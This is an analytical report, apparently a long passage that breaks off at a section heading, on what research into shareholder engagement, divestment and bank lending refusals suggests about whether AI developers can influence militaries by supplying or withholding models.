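# Engagement or divestment: what research on responsible investing suggests about AI developers and military customers

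## What are engagement and divestment, and why compare them with selling AI to militaries?

An AI developer that supplies models to a military may object to how the military wants to use them. It can keep supplying them and try to negotiate limits, or it can refuse. Investors have faced a similar choice for much longer. A shareholder who dislikes what a company does can keep the shares and press for change (engagement) or sell them (divestment). Economists and management scholars have spent decades testing whether either course changes what companies do, and their results are the closest thing to measured evidence available to an AI developer.

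In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused a Pentagon demand to drop its usage restrictions, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the blog Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. Usage restrictions are contract or policy terms that forbid a customer from using a model in certain ways. *Withholding* here means an AI developer's refusal to supply a military customer, either at all or for particular uses. A developer can therefore withhold and negotiate at the same time, for example by supplying a model for logistics but refusing it for targeting.

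### Engagement, divestment, exit and voice

Engagement means staying in a relationship and using private talks, votes or negotiation to change the other party's conduct. An investor usually begins with a letter to the chief executive or the board that states the complaint and makes a specific request. If the company agrees to talk, they meet, often several times over a year or longer. If the talks stall, the investor can file a shareholder proposal, a resolution that goes to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Some investors withdraw the proposal before the vote in return for a commitment. In the United States, even a majority vote usually does not bind the company, so a dissatisfied investor may then vote against re-electing directors. Investors sometimes skip steps or take several at once. *Active ownership on environmental and social issues* (Sjöström, 2020) adds lawsuits to the list.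 People in this field use its terms loosely, and the paper also counts divestment as a form of active ownership.

Whether engagement can force a company to act depends on the form it takes. In *Effective Voice*, a paper about the government of online communities, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish "affective" voice, which tries to persuade, from "effective" voice, which produces a binding result by a transparent process. Most engagement is affective by that test, because letters, meetings and non-binding proposals work only if management decides to listen. Elections of directors can bind, but many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders or insiders more votes per share than other owners. If the founders own 15% of the shares, and their shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, they cast about 64% of the votes and can outvote all the other investors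 combined.

In this report, divestment means selling shares or bonds, or refusing to buy them, because of what the issuer does. In business writing, the word can also mean a company's sale of one of its own divisions. Shen, Linnenluecke and Smith (2024), in *Shareholder activism, divestment, and sustainability*, review studies of both kinds. The two are easy to confuse in accounts of apartheid South Africa, because investors sold shares in companies that operated there and some of those companies sold their South African businesses.

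The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms *exit* and *voice* in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which begins with customers of a declining firm. Customers exit when they stop buying, and use voice when they complain to management or to anyone with authority over it. Hirschman thought people could do both, and that those loyal to an organisation tend to put off leaving and complain instead. Later writers applied the scheme to shareholders, treating engagement as voice and the sale of shares as exit.

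Marti, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Sustainable Investing*, find the scheme too coarse for that job. They distinguish between silent and loud divestment. A fund that quietly sells its oil shares may hope to move the share price. A university that publicly sells the same shares after student protests is addressing newspapers, regulators and other investors, and the trade itself may hardly matter. Marti and colleagues similarly distinguish shareholder proposals that seek a concession from one company from those that seek publicity for an issue across an industry. The distinction is also relevant to AI developers, who can decline a military contract privately or publicly. The two refusals could have quite different effects.

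### New shares and existing shares

The University of Virginia textbook chapter *Securities Markets* explains that a company receives the proceeds when it sells new securities to investors in the primary market. Each security is sold in that market only once. Investors then trade it among themselves in the secondary market, which includes nearly all the daily business of a stock exchange, and the company receives nothing from those trades.

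Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 included both kinds of sale. Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share and sold 956,351,354 new shares, worth about $79 billion before fees. Existing holders sold another 23,648,646, worth about $2 billion, and none of that money went to the company. Two days after setting the price, Anthropic announced that the underwriters, the banks running the sale, had taken up their option to buy a further 147 million new shares. People who bought new shares funded Anthropic, but anyone who bought a share on the exchange the following week paid its previous owner, and an investor who sold in protest that week took no money out of the company.

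Secondary trading can still affect a company indirectly through its cost of capital, the return it must offer investors to raise money. Suppose a company wants to raise $1 billion. At a share price of $100, it must issue 10 million shares. If enough protesters sell to push the price down to $90, it must issue about 11.1 million, so its existing owners give up a larger share of the business to raise the same sum. The obstacle is substitution, in which an investor, lender or supplier who leaves is replaced by another who does not share the objection. Brest, Gilson and Wolfson (2018), in *How Investors Can (and Can’t) Create Social Value*, argue that investors who care only about returns will buy the discounted shares until the discount disappears. How much of the discount they remove in practice is an empirical question.

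Brest and colleagues also describe how buyers of a listed company's shares could pay directly for better conduct. An electricity company whose shares trade at $100 could offer new ones at $120, on condition that it used the money to help convert its coal plants to gas. Buyers would in effect be donating $20 a share. They could not recall a public company making such an offer.

### Two relationships

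Evidence about how investors influence AI companies does not automatically apply to how AI companies influence militaries. Investors can use their votes, or the option of selling their shares, to press an AI company to change its policy on military customers. AI companies have a product that militaries want, and can use that to press for contract terms. Leverage, the ability to make another party accept a term it would otherwise refuse, therefore has different sources in the two cases. The danger of retaliation also differs, because a company can ignore a shareholder, while a government can punish a supplier, for example by designating it a supply-chain risk. This is a US finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it can shut the supplier out of defence work. A federal appeals court upheld such a designation against Anthropic, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds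 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

An investor who is concerned about what an army does with AI has to persuade the developer, which then has to persuade the army. Suppose, for illustration, that the investor has a one-in-three chance of persuading the developer to ask for a restriction, and that the developer, having asked, has a one-in-four chance of getting it. The investor's chance of changing the contract is then one in twelve. Even if shareholders often persuade developers, they may have little effect on military contracts.

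Researchers have done a great deal of quantitative research on investors and companies, but very little on AI developers and militaries. Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues (2020), in *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?*, found five studies of how often companies comply with investors' requests, the smallest covering 147 requests and the largest 2,152. Nobody could assemble such a sample for military AI, because there are few leading developers and few large military customers, and much of what passes between them is secret. This report therefore draws on evidence about investors. That evidence needs to be applied with care, partly because a developer supplies a product that the military uses, whereas trading existing shares supplies nothing to the company.

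Even the research on investors includes few studies of the impact of sustainable investing. Marti and colleagues began with 3,786 papers that matched keywords on the topic and ended with 69 that examined its impact on the environment and society, either theoretically or with data.

### What would count as success

Kölbel and colleagues take their idea of impact from the evaluation of foreign aid and development programmes. An activity has impact if it changes some clearly defined quantity, relative to a baseline, and the change would not have happened otherwise. They separate the company's impact on the world from the investor's impact on the company, and they treat the company's impact as a product:

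company impact = *q* × *A*

Here *A* is the amount of the company's activity and *q* is the average effect of each unit of it. Their example is a manufacturer that sells 10,000 solar panels a year, each of which avoids three tonnes of carbon emissions over its life, for a total of 30,000 tonnes. An investor whose money lets the firm make 10% more panels raises *A* and avoids another 3,000 tonnes. An investor who persuades the firm to recycle old panels, increasing the saving per panel by 10%, avoids the same additional amount by raising *q*. Engagement is mostly meant to improve *q*. Divestment might reduce a harmful company's *A* by raising its cost of capital, or improve its *q* by giving managers a reason to reform. The same division fits a developer and an army fairly well. Full withholding is meant to reduce how much the army uses AI, while a usage restriction is meant to change what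 the army uses it for.

Much of what investors count as a win is only indirectly related to either quantity. A company under pressure may make a promise, which is easy to do. It may publish a report, which gives outsiders useful information, but a company can describe its military sales accurately and go on making them. Sjöström finds that shareholder resolutions asking for transparency attract support more easily than those asking for substantive change, so a count of successful resolutions will be weighted towards disclosure. She also finds that researchers have largely not settled what tangible changes follow.

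It also matters who judges whether engagement succeeded. Semenova and Hassel's study of 355 engagement cases, which Sjöström summarises, counted a dialogue as successful when it met the goals defined for it, and a modest goal is easier to meet. Kölbel and colleagues give more weight to two studies in which companies' environmental and social ratings rose after engagement, because those ratings did not come from the people doing the engaging. Such ratings are a better check, but they don't directly measure companies' conduct.

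Success here means changed conduct. In the first relationship, an AI company changes what it supplies, to whom, or on what terms. In the second, a military acts differently than it otherwise would have. A developer that refuses a contract and keeps its word can still fail by this standard if a rival supplies an equivalent model the next month.

It is difficult to know what would have happened without an intervention, which evaluators call the counterfactual, because nobody observes it. If an AI company drops a surveillance contract six months after a pension fund's letter, the letter may have been the reason, but the contract may also have been losing money, or engineers may have been threatening to resign. Researchers can only estimate the counterfactual, usually by finding similar companies that received no letter.

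Those comparisons face the selection problem. Investors may choose targets that were already about to change, so pressure may not be the cause of a change that follows it. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 30 have privately decided to publish limits on their military sales. An investor with good contacts writes to 20 of the 100, including 15 of those 30. A year later, 75% of the companies that got a letter (15 of 20) have published limits, compared with about 19% of those that didn't (15 of 80). The letters look very effective even though they changed no company's decision.

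Investors have reasons to choose companies that are likely to comply. In the studies that Kölbel and colleagues review, companies complied more often if they had complied with earlier requests or already had high ratings. Sjöström reports one author's advice that investors write to new chief executives to gauge their willingness and pick targets accordingly. This is sensible for a fund with a small staff, but it can easily make the raw success rate overstate the effect of pressure. When investors target the worst offenders instead, the rate may understate that effect. It is just as hard to judge a developer's influence on a military, because a developer that wins a restriction through patient negotiation may have been dealing with officials who never wanted the forbidden use.

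### Moral and strategic reasons to leave

Some people would refuse to take part whatever the effect. Brest and colleagues call this "value alignment" when investors do it, meaning that they want to own only companies whose business fits their values, whether or not this affects the companies. They contrast it with "social value creation", in which the investment must change how the company behaves, and they regard alignment as much easier. Alignment can also cost investors little. By their account, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which excludes coal businesses and makers of tobacco, cluster weapons and nuclear arms, trailed an unrestricted benchmark by 0.06 percentage points a year over about a decade.

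A Tufts University summary of Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* gives avoiding complicity as a moral reason to leave a group, since people who leave no longer share in what it does. An AI developer, or one of its engineers, could refuse to work on weapons for the same reason. That reason applies even if a competitor will take the contract, because it does not depend on stopping the weapon.

A strategic reason to leave does depend on the effects of leaving. A developer that withholds its model to change what a military does is predicting that this will work, and one that keeps working with the military to win better terms is making a similar prediction. Either could be wrong, and this report is about such predictions. How often they prove right doesn't settle the separate question of whether a person may take part in something wrong in the hope of improving it.

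## Does selling shares change what companies do?

Selling existing shares takes no money out of a company, so it can affect the company's conduct only indirectly, by lowering the share price or by prompting reactions from other people, such as legislators, customers and staff. Economists have concentrated on the share price because they can model it and, to some extent, measure it.

### From a sale to a change of policy

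*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) gave the first full model of how divestment could affect companies through their share price. Suppose some investors refuse to own polluting companies. The remaining investors must then hold more of those shares than they would otherwise choose, which leaves them less diversified and more exposed to a bad year for polluters. They will accept the extra risk only if the shares are cheaper, because paying less for the same expected profits means a higher expected return. The companies' cost of capital therefore rises.

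A company in this position may drop some projects that no longer look worthwhile, and so grow more slowly. It may also reform, hoping that the objectors will buy its shares again and push the price back up. Managers who care only about shareholders' wealth will reform if the rise in the share price is worth more than the reform costs.

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* estimated, using realistic figures, that more than 20% of investors would have to be green to make any polluter reform. Existing evidence suggested that green investors held at most 10% of funds, which gave a reason to doubt that the mechanism the paper described was working at the time.

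### How much more would capital cost?

A simplified version of the model has only two stocks, one that objectors shun and one that stands for the rest of the market. The shunned stock's required return then rises by

*A* × *x* × *s*² × (1 − ρ²) × *g*/(1 − *g*)

Here *A* is investors' aversion to risk (no longer the amount of a company's activity), *x* is the shunned stock's share of the market's value, and *s* is its volatility, a measure of how widely its returns vary. The correlation ρ describes how closely the shunned stock moves with the other stock, and *g* is the objectors' share of all wealth.

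The formula comes from the extra risk that the remaining investors take on. Before anyone objects, every investor keeps a fraction *x* of their wealth in the shunned stock. Once the objectors sell, the others must raise that fraction to *x*/(1 − *g*), an increase of *x* × *g*/(1 − *g*). Because the two stocks tend to rise and fall together, these investors can offset some of the added risk by holding less of the other stock, but not the variance specific to the shunned stock, *s*²(1 − ρ²). Multiplying the extra holding by this remaining variance, and by the return that investors demand for each unit of variance, gives the formula.

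This example uses a risk aversion of 2.34, which corresponds to a stock market with a volatility of 16% that returns 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset. Investors with 10% of all wealth sell a shunned stock that makes up 1% of the market and has a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.7 with the market. The other investors' holdings of the stock rise from 1% of their wealth to about 1.11%. The required return rises by 2.34 × 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.51 × 0.111, or about 0.00012, which is 1.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that raised $1 billion would have to earn about $120,000 a year more to satisfy its investors.

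A rise of that size gives a company little reason to reform. A company that expects to pay its owners $400 million next year, and 4% more each year after that, is worth $10 billion to investors who require an 8% annual return ($400 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)). If they require another 1.2 basis points, its value falls by about $30 million, or 0.3%. Dropping a military contract to win back investors who object to it would benefit shareholders only if the contract added less than about $30 million to the company's value.

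The effect grows in proportion to *x*, and 1% is too low for AI suppliers as a group, because Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are among the most valuable companies in the world. If objectors shunned a group worth 20% of the market, with everything else unchanged, the required return would rise by about 24 basis points, and the imaginary $10 billion company would lose around $560 million of its value. This is probably an overestimate. A group that large tends to move with the rest of the market, and raising the correlation to 0.9 cuts the rise in the required return to about 9 basis points. Fewer investors would also be willing to sell, since an objector would have to give up a fifth of the market.

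Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, applied the same reasoning to American shares and estimated a rise of only 0.44 basis points. According to their slides of the same title (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2023), they classed a company as "clean" if it belonged to the FTSE4Good US index, which selects companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, and as "dirty" if it belonged only to the broader FTSE US index. The dirty companies made up 27% of the market's value. The estimate is smaller than the 1.2 basis points above, even though the shunned group is 27 times larger, for two reasons. Only about 2% of mutual fund money was in ESG funds, and the two groups of shares had a correlation of 0.93. This high correlation makes a diversified basket of dirty shares a close substitute for a basket of clean ones, so an investor who cares only about returns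 needs only a small discount to switch.

| Case | Shunned share of market | Volatility of shunned shares | Correlation | Objectors' share of wealth | Rise in required return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% | 30% | 0.7 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Larger group | 20% | 30% | 0.7 | 10% | 24 |
| Larger group, closer to the market | 20% | 30% | 0.9 | 10% | 9 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, main estimate | 27% | same as market | 0.93 | 2% | 0.44 |
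| Berk and van Binsbergen, narrower dirty group | 18% | same as market | 0.8 | 2% | 0.79 |
| Berk and van Binsbergen, highest count of objectors | 27% | same as market | 0.93 | 33% | 10.6 |

The share of objectors is the least certain of these inputs. The 33% in the last row comes from industry groups that represent impact investors, and it probably includes a lot of money whose managers would buy dirty shares at a small discount. Even so, it produces an effect of only about a tenth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Heinkel and colleagues' much lower figure of 20% is an estimate of the share needed for the first polluter to reform.

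Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in actual share prices. If ESG investors affect prices, a company's shares should rise when it joins FTSE4Good and fall when it leaves. Using holdings from 2002 to 2021, they found that shares rose 0.24% when a company joined, a change they could not distinguish from zero. Spread over the many years in which shareholders expect to receive dividends, that would be about one basis point a year.

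The price test is limited evidence because the purchases involved were small. The largest fund that followed the index, Vanguard's, had about $12 billion in 2021, when American shares were worth about $50 trillion, so it bought roughly one four-thousandth of each company that joined the index. Almost any theory would predict that a purchase of that size has little effect on the share price. The test therefore supports the claim that divestment on its present scale does little, but it is weaker evidence about what a much larger movement could do.

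Selling also changes who votes. The buyers will probably press for reform less than the sellers did, since the sellers left because they cared about the issue. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that divestment could improve a company's conduct if the buyers pressed harder.

### What happened to shares that investors shunned

The campaign against apartheid is the most famous test. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined share prices around announcements that increased the pressure, whether through new laws, shareholder action or companies voluntarily leaving South Africa. This method, called an event study, compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected given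 how the rest of the market moved, and treats the difference as investors' estimate of what the news is worth.

The announcements had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. There was also weak evidence that institutions owned more of a company's shares after it left the country. Teoh and colleagues suggested, in a passage that NextBillion quotes, that the boycott had mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". The model predicts this kind of substitution when few investors object.

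But Teoh and colleagues had another explanation for the small effect, which was that the companies did very little business in South Africa. If a company earns 1% of its profits in a country, losing all of that business should lower its share price by only about 1%, which can easily be hidden by an ordinary day's trading. The study is therefore good evidence that the boycott did not much hurt these companies' owners, but it can't show how investors would treat a company whose main business was what they objected to.

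Alcohol, tobacco and casino companies come closer to that case. Hong and Kacperczyk's *The Price of Sin* (2009) compared these "sin stocks" with similar American shares. Pension funds and other institutions that answer to public opinion held less of them, fewer analysts covered them, and they returned a few percentage points more a year. If the returns are higher because objectors shun the shares, those objectors have made capital considerably more expensive for these companies.

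The two-stock model cannot easily explain a gap that large. With the figures from the worked example, investors with about 90% of all wealth would have to shun a stock to raise its required return by even one percentage point. Either the model leaves out something important or the high returns have another cause. The lawsuits against tobacco companies are an obvious candidate, since investors may have wanted compensation for the risk of ruinous damages. Profitability is another possible cause. Blitz and Fabozzi's *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) found that the premium disappeared after adjusting for the tendency of profitable companies that invest cautiously to earn higher returns, whatever they sell.

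Luo and Balvers (2014), in *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, defend the boycott explanation. In their model, investors who don't join a boycott are overexposed to whatever moves the prices of the boycotted shares, so they demand a higher return from any share that moves with them. This "boycott risk premium" accounts for the sin stocks' extra returns, and they report that lawsuits, neglect by analysts and difficulty of trading cannot readily explain it. The model also implies that part of the penalty falls on companies nobody meant to target, which is awkward for campaigners.

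In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) list nine studies from 2014 to 2024 which suggest that investors with climate concerns have already changed the cost of capital for polluting and clean companies. They call this conclusion contentious, because other investors may have taken the opposite side of the trades, and they take no position on it. They ask what polluters would do if divestment did raise their cost of capital.

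### What polluters do when capital costs more

Hartzmark and Shue argue that a polluter under financial pressure may well become dirtier, contrary to the usual assumption that it will shrink or clean up. They reason that cleaner production generally needs money up front and pays back slowly. They value a project as *C*/(*r* − *g*), where *C* is next year's cash, *r* is the cost of capital and *g* is the rate at which the cash grows.

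Suppose a dirty project will pay $6 million every year, while a clean one will pay $4 million next year and 2% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 6%, both are worth $100 million. At 7%, the dirty project is worth about $86 million and the clean one $80 million. A company that was indifferent between them at 6% would prefer the dirty one at 7%, because a higher rate reduces the value of later income more.

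They tested this on emissions data from 2002 to 2020, sorting companies into fifths by greenhouse gas emissions per $1 million of revenue. They counted each company's own emissions and those from the energy it bought. On average, the dirtiest fifth ("brown" companies) emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the cleanest fifth ("green" companies), which were mostly in insurance, healthcare and finance. An insurer such as Travelers has so little left to cut that eliminating its emissions entirely would reduce emissions by less than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta, a supplier of cement and other building materials.

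When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, brown companies emitted 6.2 tonnes more per $1 million of revenue, while green companies' emissions hardly changed. Brown companies that fell into the worst tenth on measures of financial distress increased their emissions by roughly 40 to 75 tonnes per $1 million of revenue. The effects of good and bad financial years were larger after five years than after one. This is evidence against explaining the rise only by sales falling faster than companies could close plants.

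Lower emissions might make a company's capital cheaper, rather than the reverse. Hartzmark and Shue therefore repeated the test with the returns and capital costs of the rest of a company's industry, which one company's emissions should barely affect. They also used changes in investors' demand for dividends. When demand is high, companies that pay high dividends have higher share prices for reasons that have little to do with how well the business is doing. In those years, brown companies with high dividends cut their emissions by 43 more tonnes per $1 million than other brown companies did, a reduction of about 2.6%. Several methods with different weaknesses therefore point in the same direction.

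The headline finding sounds more alarming than it should. Green companies emitted about 5 tonnes per $1 million on average, which implies around 1,300 for brown ones, so an extra 6.2 tonnes is an increase of about half a per cent. If divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, the implied increase is less than 30 kilograms. On these two sets of estimates, today's divestment raises polluters' emissions, but by a trivial amount.

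The tests also measured emissions relative to revenue. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink a polluter and eventually close it, which is all some campaigners want. Few of the changes in financing costs they studied came from divestment. A company that expects investors to return once it reforms might respond differently from one facing a general rise in interest rates.

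That hope of winning investors back is the final step in the model of Heinkel and colleagues, but Hartzmark and Shue found little basis for it in practice. Sustainable funds rewarded percentage cuts in emissions, which are easy for a company that emits very little, and they rewarded green companies more than brown ones for the same percentage cut. They also held less than the market's share of whole brown industries, including the cleanest companies in them. How far they avoided a brown company hardly depended on whether it had recently improved, so a brown company that cleaned up could not expect them to come back. A 2026 version of the paper, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reaches the same conclusions.

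Investors who object to military AI could make the same mistake. If they exclude every company that supplies an army, a developer that supplies one gains nothing from them by accepting strict usage restrictions.

Heath and colleagues' *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) found, according to Hartzmark and Shue, that sustainable funds bought shares in companies with good environmental records, which then did not improve further. Heath and colleagues argue that a threat to sell can work only if selling would noticeably move the share price, and they cite Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate as a reason to think it would not.

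Gantchev, Giannetti and Li's work, which Shen and colleagues include among the 40 most influential papers on shareholder activism and divestment, is more encouraging. They studied sales of shares after environmental and social incidents, such as spills and labour scandals, and found that companies whose shareholders cared about these matters tended to improve their policies afterwards. Companies don't plan such incidents, so studying them reduces the selection problem. Some of the problem remains because a scandal also attracts regulators, journalists and angry customers, and companies with concerned shareholders may have concerned customers as well. Still, when a specific incident prompts a sale, managers at least know what they would have to fix, unlike with a blanket exclusion.

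### Effects on other companies

Nearly all of these studies look for change at the company whose shares investors sold. Chang and Hong (2026), in *Impact Trickles Down*, argue that this misses much of the effect of leaving. Their theory covers banks, workers and suppliers as well as investors, and assumes that some of them, the "purpose-driven", dislike being connected with a company that does harm. A company reduces harm to attract and keep them, and the more of them it has, the more it reduces harm.

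The results depend on whether harm grows with output. If it doesn't, purpose-driven people stay where they are and share the cost of reducing the harm. If harm does grow with output, as with most pollution, the most productive companies would face the largest clean-up bills, so they find it cheaper to outbid others for banks and workers who don't care about the harm. The purpose-driven people then leave for cleaner companies, where they seem to achieve nothing because their new partners were already behaving well.

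The gain comes at a different company from the one the lender leaves. Suppose a large bank stops lending to an oil company and lends to a cleaner manufacturer instead. It displaces the manufacturer's previous lender, a smaller bank that also cares about pollution. The smaller bank has to find another borrower, which cuts its emissions to secure the loan. A researcher who studied only the oil company would miss that cut and report that the large bank's departure had failed.

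This is a serious objection to judging divestment by its targets alone, although so far it is only a theory. Chang and Hong illustrate it with numbers for banks' climate commitments after the 2015 Paris Agreement, but they haven't traced an actual chain of displacement. The theory also fits some kinds of leaving better than others, because it assumes a direct relationship in which each side has reason to want the other, as an employer and a skilled engineer do. Anonymous sellers on a stock exchange displace nobody in this way, though very large funds whose presence a company values might. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) model a separate question, how selling compares with voting.

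### Stigma and politics

Many supporters of divestment accept that it barely affects the cost of capital but say that was never its purpose. The Daily Bruin (2014) reported that when Welch presented the South African findings at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sam Appel, a student in the campus campaign against fossil fuels, replied that divestment was a political tool, not an economic one. On this view, a public sale by a well-known institution marks the company or industry as disreputable, which makes it easier for politicians to restrict the business and makes other people reluctant to deal with it.

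Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, told Bloomberg News how such pressure might reach a company that refuses to change. He said it would lose access to bank finance and insurance, young people would not want to work for it, and social media would turn its customers away. Several of these effects could cost a company far more than a one-basis-point rise in its cost of capital. But this was a prediction about companies that resist reform in general, whether or not anyone has sold their shares.

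South Africa fits the political argument in some respects. Universities and pension funds divested, the campaign became a national issue, and in 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which restricted trade and lending. Divestment may have helped to produce the law, but the same sequence would be expected if public anger at apartheid produced both the divestment and the law. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to compare, for example, members of Congress whose local universities had divested with otherwise similar members whose local universities had not.

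The share price evidence counts against the argument that stigma makes companies lose customers, staff or legal freedom. Investors should have anticipated such losses and marked the shares down when the pressure increased, but Teoh and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. According to the Daily Bruin, Welch also found no statistically significant change in the Johannesburg stock market in response to the 1986 sanctions, and concluded that even a worldwide embargo seemed to have had no economic effect. If that is right, any contribution the campaign made to ending apartheid probably did not come through financial damage.

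Divestment could still have put pressure on South Africa through diplomatic isolation, or through the effect on white South Africans of seeing their country treated as an outcast. Share prices would not necessarily reflect either, so the financial evidence doesn't rule out the political argument, though it doesn't offer much support for it. The tobacco industry suggests that this kind of pressure has limits. Institutions have shunned the industry for decades and governments have taxed and restricted it heavily, yet its companies remain profitable and still sell cigarettes.

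A campaign against military uses of AI would face a further difficulty, because the government that would have to restrict the sales is also the customer. A legislature can still act against the executive's wishes, as Congress did when it passed the 1986 sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto.

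## Does refusing to lend work better than selling shares?

Refusing a company a loan deprives it of money, whereas selling its shares only changes who owns them. Companies also have to go back to lenders regularly. A mining company with $500 million of loans falling due evenly over five years must repay or replace $100 million a year, even if it builds nothing new. Of the kinds of financial pressure researchers have studied, refusing to lend is the closest to an AI developer's refusal to supply a military, because both withhold something the other side wants to use.

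The effect of refusing to lend still depends on whether someone else steps in, but a lender is harder to replace than a shareholder. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a listed share in seconds. A bank asked to finance a power station has to study the borrower's accounts, contracts and prospects, and the borrower's existing bank has learned things over the years that its rivals don't know. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, argue that this makes changing banks expensive. Markets for large loans are also divided by region and type of lender, so there may be few replacements. Green and Vallee therefore expect refusals to matter even if a fairly small proportion of lenders refuse, whereas in models of share prices a very large proportion of investors must sell for divestment to matter.

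### Banks that stopped financing coal

Green and Vallee studied coal because they thought refusing finance was most likely to work there. Coal mines and power stations need a lot of money up front. Most of it is debt, which banks either lend themselves or raise by selling bonds for the company. The banks that adopted policies against coal had previously provided 60% of the industry's debt.

Few of these policies were complete bans. Green and Vallee read 126 policy statements from 82 banks and scored each policy by the share of 14 kinds of coal financing that it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG, which excluded only new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines, scored 0.14. Barclays, whose policy tightens in stages until 2030, scored 0.93.

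Green and Vallee then measured each coal company's exposure to the policies, using the banks that had financed it between 2009 and 2013. If a company had raised 60% of its debt through a bank that later scored 0.9 and 40% through one that scored 0.1, its exposure was 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Using these older relationships helps with the selection problem, because a company that chose its bank in 2010 was not reacting to a policy from 2018. They also compared companies within the same country and year, which removes the effect of national climate laws that apply to all of them.

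A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) raised about 20% less debt a year. This figure is rough because the method adds one to every amount to include years with no borrowing, which makes the percentage depend partly on the units. The chance that a company raised any debt in a given year, a simpler measure, fell by 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6% of its usual level. Green and Vallee found no evidence that exposed companies formed new relationships with banks that had no coal policy, or that they issued more shares instead.

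When several banks had dealt with the same company, those with strong policies cut their financing more than the others did in the same year. This suggests that the banks weren't simply leaving companies that already wanted to borrow less. Earlier trends in a bank's coal business also didn't predict how strong its policy would be. However, five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so anything else unusual about those banks' clients could distort it.

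The effects differed a lot between companies:

| Coal companies | Change in annual debt raised, per standard deviation of exposure | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | −36% | Yes |
| Larger | −14% | No |
| More dependent on coal | −34% | Yes |
| Less dependent on coal | −11% | No |
| Mining | −27% | Yes |
| Power generation | −7% | No |

Green and Vallee also found that after 2015, a power plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41% more likely to close in a given year than a plant whose owner had no exposure. If 2% of unexposed plants closed each year, for example, about 2.8% of the exposed ones would. There was no such difference before 2015. Emissions also fell at exposed plants, including those that stayed open, probably because their owners ran them less.

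The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies prevented one gigatonne of greenhouse gas emissions from coal plants between 2015 and 2021, without subtracting the emissions from whatever replaced the coal power. The later journal version puts the reduction from energy production at 0.62 gigatonnes. Coal-fired power stations emit roughly 10 gigatonnes a year, so the later figure is about 1% of their emissions over the period.

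This account has a gap, because the evidence on closures and emissions comes from power plants, and power companies' borrowing hardly fell. Green and Vallee suggest that these companies could still borrow for cleaner projects, which many of the policies allowed. If so, the banks changed what the companies spent money on more than how much they could raise. That is plausible, but the study's evidence that refusal reduced coal miners' borrowing is stronger than its evidence that refusal closed power plants.

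### Broader climate promises

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied a vaguer commitment. Between 2015 and 2018, 27 banks joined the Science Based Targets initiative, whose members promise to set targets for cutting emissions in line with climate science. Joining did not oblige a bank to refuse any particular loan. Kacperczyk and Peydró followed 2,216 companies in many industries and, like Green and Vallee, used old banking relationships to identify which companies the commitments would affect.

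The banks did change their lending. Among companies with ties to a committed bank, those with emissions one standard deviation above average had their bank debt fall by 10.4% and their total debt by 5.5%, relative to similar companies without such ties. Committed banks were less likely than other banks to join a new loan to the same high emitter, but when they did join, they lent as much as before. Borrowing costs rose only slightly. Companies therefore lost access to some loans, whereas models of share sales predict a small rise in the cost of capital.

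High emitters cut their investment by 4%, but their emissions didn't fall any faster, even after three years. Companies with ties to committed banks did reduce their direct emissions by 29% on average. But the high emitters among them, which lost the most credit, made no larger percentage cut than the rest, so losing credit probably doesn't explain the reduction.

The heavy emitters' environmental ratings did improve, mostly because of a component that measures awareness of opportunities such as clean technology. Their environmental spending did not detectably change, although few companies reported it. Kacperczyk and Peydró regard this as a sign of greenwashing. The banks also cut lending to high emitters that had made climate pledges of their own. Like the sustainable funds that Hartzmark and Shue studied, they seem to have given polluters little prospect of regaining finance by promising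 to reform.

Three years is a short time in heavy industry, so some emissions reductions may have come later. The result for borrowing also loses statistical significance when Kacperczyk and Peydró compare companies only within the same narrow industry, though the estimate stays about the same size. Some of the lending probably moved from dirty industries to clean ones.

The two studies can both be right. A coal power company short of money may close an old plant, which cuts its emissions. A cement maker in the same position may keep its old kilns running and cancel the efficient new one. The coal policies also differed in specifying which loans a bank would refuse. Green and Vallee's results hardly changed when they accounted for banks' membership of the Science Based Targets initiative, so the specific bans seem to have had an effect of their own.

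### Who replaces the lender or the owner?

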